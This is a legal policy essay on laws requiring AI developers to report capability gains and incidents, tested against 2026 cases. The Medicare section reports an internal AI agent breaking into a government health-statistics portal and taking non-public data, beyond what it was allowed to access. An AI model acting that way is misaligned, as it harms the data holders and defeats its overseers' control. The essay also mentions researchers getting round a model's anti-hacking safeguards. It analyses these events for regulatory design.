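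Constructive knowledge also covers what a careful developer would have known. US rules on health data treat a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". This gives companies a reason to look, but a court must still decide how much looking was enough, and industry custom doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tug owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most other owners had not fitted radios either.

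A reporting law could treat a developer as careful if it ran the required tests on schedule and read the results.

The US rules on dangerous consumer products combine reporting deadlines with a test of what a company should have known in a workable way. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a reportable defect or risk. If the information is unclear, the company normally has up to 10 working days to investigate. The rules allow five working days for information to reach the chief executive from an employee who could appreciate its significance, and they treat the company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care. In the EU, the 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of the breach. Data protection authorities take that to mean a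 reasonable degree of certainty, so an unread log would probably not start the clock.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows why the starting point matters. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

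No AI reporting law applied, but the dates show what different rules would have required. The second row of the table is based on the assumption that a careful company would have found the breach within a week.

| What starts the deadline | Starting date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach itself | 19 June | 22 June | 4 July |
| When a careful company would have known | 26 June | 29 June | 11 July |
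| Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 12 August at the latest | 15 August | 27 August |
| A firm conclusion, if the company reached it only when it wrote the email | 10 September | 13 September | 25 September |

The choice of starting point moves the due date by up to 83 days, compared with 12 days for the choice between 72 hours and 15 days. OpenAI's email would have been late under the first three rules and on time under the last, although its own August record would make it hard to argue that it reached no conclusion until September. The assumption of one week also favors the regulator. A court would have little to guide it in deciding how quickly a company should be able to find one break-in among billions of runs.

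The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*), but the government caused some of the delay. A reporting law should name the office that receives reports and require it to have someone on duty, especially if companies must report within hours.

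### Who sets the number

Congress could write the margin for capability gains into a statute or tell an agency to set it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, finds that agencies usually have more technical expertise and can change a rule faster, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Many laws put a general definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation.

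Under California's vetoed bill SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the training-compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, powerful models could have cost less than that to train, and the law would not have covered them. An earlier version had covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have continued to cover models that capable as training became more efficient.

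Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). If a statute requires developers to report "material" gains, a court will now decide for itself what "material" means, although the agency's opinion may persuade it. But *Loper Bright* recognises that Congress can authorise an agency to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within its powers and gave good reasons. A statute should therefore require a report of any gain "above the margin that the agency sets by regulation".

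FRONTIER directs the Under Secretary to issue criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification", but its rulemaking section gives no similar instruction for "loss of control". A court might therefore have to define that phrase without an agency rule to defer to.

Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement that courts have usually found easy to satisfy. The statement of purpose that LawAI recommends for avoiding bad proxies would also help meet it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts demand clearer authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that if courts apply the doctrine to AI, only clear authorisation from Congress will support a federal power to restrict models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise sees only a narrow path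 for federal rules on open-weight models. A duty to submit test results is a smaller step than a power to withdraw a product, but Congress would still be wise to state the duty explicitly.

An agency might prefer to adopt a test maintained by an outside body such as METR or AISI. Federal agencies can incorporate a published standard by reference, but only in the specific edition that the Office of the Federal Register approves. If the outside body improves the test, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. That protects developers from obligations that change without notice, but the legal test may be one that models can already pass easily.

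The standard must also be reasonably available to the people it binds, which conflicts with keeping test tasks secret. The agency could publish the scoring method, the token budget, the margin and some sample tasks, but keep the actual test tasks confidential, as examiners do with exam questions. A developer that disputed a result could ask the court to let an independent expert inspect the tasks.

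FRONTIER lets the Under Secretary raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms. Those advances normally call for a lower threshold. If training became twice as efficient every year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover the new model.

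The restriction protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its own reach. Raising the threshold also relieves developers of duties, so it is unlikely to lead to unexpected penalties. But a similar restriction on the margin for capability gains would be a mistake, because a regulator that found its margin too wide would have to wait for Congress while dangerous gains went unreported. It would be better to allow changes in both directions and give developers time to prepare for stricter ones. FRONTIER already delays any change for at least 180 days after publication.

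The EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks without a new law each time. Elected politicians stay involved because the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an amendment, normally within three months.

### Compelled reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A developer could argue that a reporting duty makes it describe its own product as dangerous. Two 2024 decisions by a federal appeals court give this argument some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the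 risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. The state pointed out that these assessments would be confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied.

Governments have long required businesses to file factual reports, including on drug reactions and large cash payments. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets governments require factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising if the burden is reasonable. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is a closer precedent for a confidential report to a regulator, which is not advertising. In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to disclosing its holdings to the SEC, distinguishing disclosure to a regulator from forced speech to the public.

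A reporting law is therefore safest if it requires developers to report facts, such as "The model completed 14-hour tasks with 50 million tokens". A company could object to having to say "The model poses a catastrophic risk", because that is an opinion on a subject of public controversy. On FRONTIER's reporting form, the developer gives "the reason why such incident is a critical safety incident", which comes close to stating that opinion. The form could instead have the developer identify which clause of the definition the facts might meet.

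The same distinction makes the developer's prediction the baseline most open to legal challenge of the three. A release score is a fact and an official trend forecast is the government's own statement, but a prediction is the developer's opinion about the future. Securities law offers a partial answer, since it already requires listed companies to disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their business. A legislature could also avoid the problem by making predictions voluntary. A developer's results would then be compared with its prediction if it filed one, and with its release scores otherwise.

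Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech. This uncertainty matters more for a law that requires permission to publish weights than for one that requires a report after release, because a reporting requirement doesn't prevent publication.

EU law separates facts from admissions for a different reason. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company provide facts and documents, even damaging ones, but could not make it admit to breaking the law.

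### Power without a written threshold

On 12 June 2026, without any published threshold, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated.

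On 26 June, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and the models returned on 1 July.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The letter gives the company clear notice of what to stop doing, but it does not address the other danger the Supreme Court identified in *Grayned*, that officials can choose their targets as they please. Other developers could not tell from it which abilities would lead to their receiving a letter too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had not said publicly what the threat was or how a company could remove it.

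The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called it plausible but the facts murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. Commerce also had to treat answering a user's question over the internet as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies had relied on published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce concluded that remote access to software was not an export. A company that Commerce tried to fine for earlier conduct would have a good fair-notice defence.

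A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult because the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary court review, in which a judge asks whether an agency gave adequate reasons. A judge would also have had little evidence to examine. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) reports that the government presented its case to Anthropic orally and that the two sides' accounts conflict. The government and Anthropic settled through private letters, which set no standard for later cases.

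The government's wider arrangements for frontier models are no clearer. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency identifies the covered models through a classified benchmarking process, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the framework was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear even which models it covered. The executive order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But Conner's earlier article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), argues that a company will hardly feel free to refuse after watching the government shut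 down a rival's models. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Discretion lets officials respond quickly to a danger that no legislator listed. A published threshold might also help an adversary work out what the government can and can't detect. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. These are reasons to give officials an emergency power, but they don't justify leaving the ordinary reporting duty unwritten. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall. An unwritten standard makes this more likely because a company can't know which disclosures could lead to a recall.

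A written reporting threshold would have given both sides a dated safety file and a result from a named test to compare with it, though it would not have decided whether Fable 5 should stay on the market. Before acting, the government could have checked Anthropic's claim that rival models had the same ability, and a court could have checked it afterwards. For the emergency power itself, War on the Rocks recommends written findings, strict time limits and judicial review. Commerce could also publish the technical thresholds that concern it as a formal export control, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers could test against them before release.

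## A sample clause combining the baselines, tested on four cases

A written threshold needs a baseline, and each of the three has its own weaknesses.

| | Tests before release | Developer's own prediction | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law measures | How far a new result exceeds the score in the safety file | How far a new result exceeds the top of the range the developer filed | How far a new result exceeds the line fitted to earlier models |
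| Who holds the record | The developer, with a deposited copy | The developer, with a deposited copy | The regulator or an outside research group |
| How early it warns | As soon as someone gets a better result | As soon as a result passes the range, or at filing if a high forecast triggers safeguards | Only after enough comparable scores exist |
| Main source of false alarms | Improvements the developer had planned | Bad luck with an honest forecast | A line that nobody has updated since the whole field sped up |
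| Easiest way to game it | Test hard at release and lightly afterwards | Forecast high or wide | Dispute the choice of models, dates and fitting method |

A trick that works against one baseline usually fails against the others. A padded forecast doesn't change the score in the safety file, and a single developer can do little to move an industry trend. A law could therefore use all three baselines, though this would mean more reports.

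### The clause

This text is an illustration and comes from no existing bill. "The Office" is the regulator.

> 1. This section covers every frontier model that a developer tests, uses or supplies to anyone.
> 2. The listed domains are cyberattack, cryptanalysis, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research.
> 3. Before testing a model in a listed domain, the developer shall deposit with the Office a forecast range for the highest result that any competent tester will obtain within 12 months. Before supplying the model to anyone outside the company, it shall deposit its own test results. Until then, the recorded result is the one for its most capable earlier model, or zero if there is none. Later versions of a model keep its recorded result until the developer reports a higher one.
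> 4. The developer shall report any result that reaches the floor for its domain and exceeds at least one of the following:
>    (a) the recorded result, by more than the margin;
>    (b) the top of the forecast range; or
>    (c) the Office's published trend, by more than the margin.
> 5. The time limits in paragraph 6 run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that paragraph 4 applies, or would have learned it by running the required tests on schedule and reading the results.
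> 6. Within 72 hours, the developer shall file a first report stating the model, the domain, the result and which part of paragraph 4 applies. Within 30 days, it shall either file a full report on the test conditions, the likely cause and any change to safeguards, or withdraw the first report after a retest on new tasks. It need not file a full report if only 4(a) applies and its safeguards are adequate for the top of its forecast range.
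> 7. A business that works in a listed domain and obtains a result above the floor from another company's model shall tell that company or the Office within 72 hours.

The Office would set the floors and margins by regulation. In the cases below, the margin is double the recorded result for 4(a) and six months for 4(c). The floor for cyberattack is either a four-hour task or a working attack on widely used software. Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, has no natural score, so the Office would have to use levels. Level 1 might be an attack on an experimental or deliberately weakened algorithm, level 2 a mathematical weakness in an algorithm now in use, and level 3 a practical attack on such an algorithm. In these cases, the floor for cryptanalysis is level 2 and the margin is zero, so any result above the recorded level exceeds the margin.

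### What each phrase is for

The list of domains keeps the number of tests manageable. Cryptanalysis has its own entry because a simulated attack on a company network doesn't measure that skill.

A developer must file its forecast before testing so that it can't write the forecast to fit the result, and must file its results before anyone else gets the model so that it can't change them after an awkward discovery. An unreleased model has no results on file, so without the fallback to an earlier model, nothing could exceed 4(a) until release. The last sentence of paragraph 3 prevents a developer from splitting a large gain into small updates.

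"Whichever is met first" means that a result has to exceed only one of the three limits. A developer with a padded forecast would still have to report under 4(a), and one that had inflated its recorded result might still have to under 4(c). The floor excludes surprises too small to matter.

Paragraph 5 uses FRONTIER's knowledge standard, so a developer can't delay the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion. The paragraph's second half removes any advantage in skipping a required test or not reading the log.

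The first report is short so that a developer can file it within 72 hours and so that it contains little worth stealing. To reward accurate forecasts, the exemption in paragraph 6 lets a developer send only a few lines if it planned, predicted and prepared for a large improvement. Without the condition about safeguards, a developer could qualify just by making a high forecast.

Paragraph 7 covers outsiders. It uses only the floor because a security company can't see another company's confidential baseline, and so can't know whether a result exceeds it.

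### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

This section uses four cases to compare the clause with the two U.S. House bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill was law during these events, so the comparison assumes that both bills and the clause were in force throughout.

Anthropic was already calling Mythos Preview a leap when it gave selected organisations access in April, so it must have had a strong test result before then. The clause would have compared that result with the deposit for Anthropic's most capable earlier model. If the result was more than double, 4(a) would have required Anthropic to submit a first report within 72 hours.

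The trend test would have been met later, in June, when Epoch AI published an estimate that put the model about seven months ahead, more than the six-month margin. Whether 4(b) applied depends on a forecast that no law required Anthropic to file. If Anthropic had predicted the leap and prepared for it, the short report would have been enough until June, when 4(c) would have required a full one.

A July result from the same model tests the floor. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also used it to find a better attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use, so both were at level 1 and the clause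 would not have required Anthropic to report them.

By December, unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. A critic could fairly say that the floor was too high and that a report in July would have been a useful warning. Lowering the floor to level 1 would lead to reports about academic progress, since cryptographers routinely attack weakened algorithms to learn about the full ones. For cryptanalysis, those extra reports are probably worthwhile, because organisations can take years to replace their cryptography.

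The AI Incident Reporting Act's cyber clause would probably have covered Mythos Preview, with a report due within seven days. But the bill applies only to models that the Secretary of Commerce has designated. Its wording allows the Secretary either to designate every model above a threshold, which would cover a new model as soon as it crossed the threshold, or to list models by name. With a list, the developer of a new model would have no duty to report until the model was added, including during the weeks when a report would be most useful.

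Under FRONTIER, Anthropic would have had no incident to report, but it would have had to publish a transparency report, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, by the day it deployed the model. If it had supplied the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could have postponed publication as long as it sent the report to the government by that day. The government would have learned how Anthropic assessed the risks, but not whether the model's capabilities had exceeded the company's expectations.

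### The PHP flaws, October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit found one of them in 2024. The maintainers knew of no way to use it to run code on a server and could not agree on a fix. A researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw.

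The models contributed mainly to exploitation. *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account of the work (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), says that demonstrating an attack took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage. With frontier models, the team built working attacks and adapted them to several applications in hours. They took over test installations of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used programs for running websites, without a password. A test that counted only newly discovered flaws would have missed much of this gain, because one of the flaws had been known for two years.

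Calif had obtained a result above the floor from another company's model. If the deadline ran from Calif's report to PHP on 11 August, paragraph 7 would have required it to tell OpenAI or the Office by 14 August. Calif credits another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. If that person was working alone, paragraph 7 would not have applied to them, because it covers only businesses.

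OpenAI said on 21 October that it had led the response for the past two months, so it knew by about 21 August. Any first report would have been due around 24 August, eight weeks before the patches.

Whether OpenAI owed a report depends on what it had deposited for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the file recorded only attacks on known, simple flaws, 4(a) would have applied. If it already recorded that the model could chain obscure flaws into an attack on heavily used software, the PHP result was expected and OpenAI would not have had to report it.

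The clause works badly here because Calif was auditing PHP, not running a benchmark, so the finding had no score. The Office would have had to judge whether one success exceeded an entry in a file. For a full report, OpenAI could measure the capability by giving the model the unpatched code and the same tools, making 20 attempts without expert help and 20 with it, and recording how many in each set produced a working attack. That would also show how much the human experts had contributed.

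Any report in August would have risked revealing the flaws before a patch existed. The secrecy broke down in October. According to Greig, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the PHP Foundation says the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix too early, which let attackers study it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. A first report under the clause would not have to name PHP. It would be enough to report a "working attack on widely used server software", and the technical details could wait for the patch.

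The AI Incident Reporting Act would have handled OpenAI's duty to report better than the sample clause. Its cyber provision mentions the discovery, exploitation and chaining of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI would have had seven days to report whether or not it had expected the result. But the bill puts duties only on companies that train a designated model or substantially modify one, so Calif and Wiz would have had no duties under it.

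FRONTIER would not have required an incident report, because the bill counts only harm from a catastrophic risk, and an attempted attack is not harm. Unlike the state laws, it lists help with a "cyber weapon" as one way a model can contribute to such a risk. But even if an attack in October had caused that kind of harm, the reporting period would have started about eight weeks after OpenAI learned of the flaws.

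### The cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in recent months "while testing unreleased models". According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

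A law limited to deployed models would not have required either company to report. FRONTIER treats a model as deployed once the developer lets outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software, unless the main aim is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, Mythos Preview was deployed in April, although the public could not use it, because its users were securing their own software. GPT-5.6 Sol was deployed to Calif for the same reason. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled across the finish line*, describes Patch the Planet as giving open-source projects access to OpenAI's otherwise restricted cybersecurity models, so a law that covered only public releases might have missed that case as well. The models behind the cryptographic findings were not deployed, and would not have been even if the companies had lent them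 to outside evaluators.

One reason to limit the clause to deployed models is that customers can't misuse a model they don't have. Another is that developers test many half-trained versions, and the regulator would learn little from a report on each. But an unreleased model can still do harm, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and thieves can steal its weights.

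Cryptanalysis adds another reason to cover internal models, because anyone who obtains a written mathematical attack can use it without the model. Keeping the model private protects the public only as long as the attack also stays private and nobody else finds it. The joint statement points out that American labs are not the only ones.

The clause therefore covers any model that a developer tests, but limits the burden by counting only results that reach the floor and exceed a limit already on record. A half-trained version that performs worse than the last model would normally not exceed any recorded limit.

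Anthropic's record for cryptanalysis would have been at most the level 1 attacks of July. A weakness in cryptography now in use is at level 2 or above, so 4(a) would have applied. It would also have applied to OpenAI if the company's file recorded nothing above level 1. Each company would have had 72 hours to send a few lines to the Office. From the two reports together, the Office would have learned that separate teams with different models were reaching this kind of result and that others might soon do so.

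Both companies say they reported the weaknesses to the US government promptly, though no such law required it. They are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines, so the public can't tell whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. A legal duty would create a dated record, even if only a confidential one, and would bind less cooperative companies.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no release requirement, so it would probably have covered these findings, again if the Secretary's designation applied to unreleased models. Each company would have had seven days to report. The Secretary would then have had 30 days to inform ten party leaders and committee chairs in Congress, or 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing.

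FRONTIER would have required less because, like the New York and Illinois laws, it requires large developers only to submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Testing may not count as "use", and a company might leave out a weakness it considered no immediate threat. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the summaries. If many did, dozens of offices might hold information about a flaw that the companies had restricted even among their own staff. Under either bill, it would be safer to report the capability without the method.

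The clause also doesn't require the Office to warn anyone after it receives a report. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two labs and the officials they consult. The official warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December, three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. A critic could reasonably ask for an eighth paragraph giving the Office 30 days to decide which software maintainers, standards bodies and foreign governments to warn, and making it responsible for a single public notice.

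### An invented false alarm

Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 cyber tasks at release. For this test, the Office uses a doubling of the odds of success as the margin and 20% as the floor. The developer then updates the model by training it further on public web pages. Unknown to the developer, some of those pages contain worked solutions to 30 of the tasks.

On 1 March the updated model solves 59 tasks. The odds have slightly more than doubled, from 0.67 to 1.44, so 4(a) applies and the developer files a first report on 4 March. Two days later an engineer notices that the model solved all 30 of one group of tasks but only 29 of the other 70, about the same rate as before. A search of the training data finds the leaked solutions.

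The developer can't withdraw the report on the basis of the leak alone, because the model might also have improved. It must also test the model on new tasks, since otherwise a company could blame a leak for any inconvenient score. The developer runs 100 new tasks, and the model solves 42. At the usual 5% error rate, this result rules out the odds of solving a task having risen by a factor of more than about 1.7, which is below the margin. The developer withdraws the report on 20 March.

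Both bills handle this case better than the clause. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the developer would have found the leak within its seven days and would no longer have believed it had anything to report. FRONTIER would have required nothing, because a test score is not an incident. But the short report took little work and gave the Office useful information. Other developers may have trained on the same pages, so the Office should replace the 30 tasks and check whether the leak has distorted its trend line.

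### What critics would change

Developers would object most to "whichever is met first". If each of the three limits had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the chances were independent, an unchanged model would exceed at least one limit 14% of the time in a single domain, and 46% of the time in at least one of four domains. Requiring a result to exceed at least two limits would cut those figures to about 0.7% and 3%. In practice, all three comparisons use the same test result, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

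The four cases suggest that the change would delay or prevent too many reports. It might have prevented the false alarm. But if Anthropic had forecast its leap, the first report on Mythos Preview would have had to wait for the trend estimate in June. The PHP and cryptographic findings had no scores to compare with a trend, so the developers might never have had to report them unless the findings had also exceeded the developers' own forecasts. A compromise would be to require routine test scores to exceed two limits, but a working attack or another result already demonstrated outside a test to exceed only one.

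A second criticism is that the list of domains relies on hindsight, since it includes cryptanalysis because of the events of 2026. Someone drafting in 2025 might have copied the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess. Cryptanalysis would then have been covered only as a kind of cyberattack, if at all, and a developer that tested only simulated network attacks could have technically complied. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary add capabilities by rulemaking, but only after somebody has thought of the danger. The clause could also require developers to report any other gain they know is material to their safeguards. That wording is vaguer, but it is the only part of the clause that could cover an unlisted danger.

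Rewording the clause could not make it cover a developer outside the country's jurisdiction. If a foreign developer found the same cryptographic weaknesses, it would have no duty to report them to the Office, and the first evidence of the discovery might be an attack. Reports from domestic developers would still help by showing which systems to replace first.
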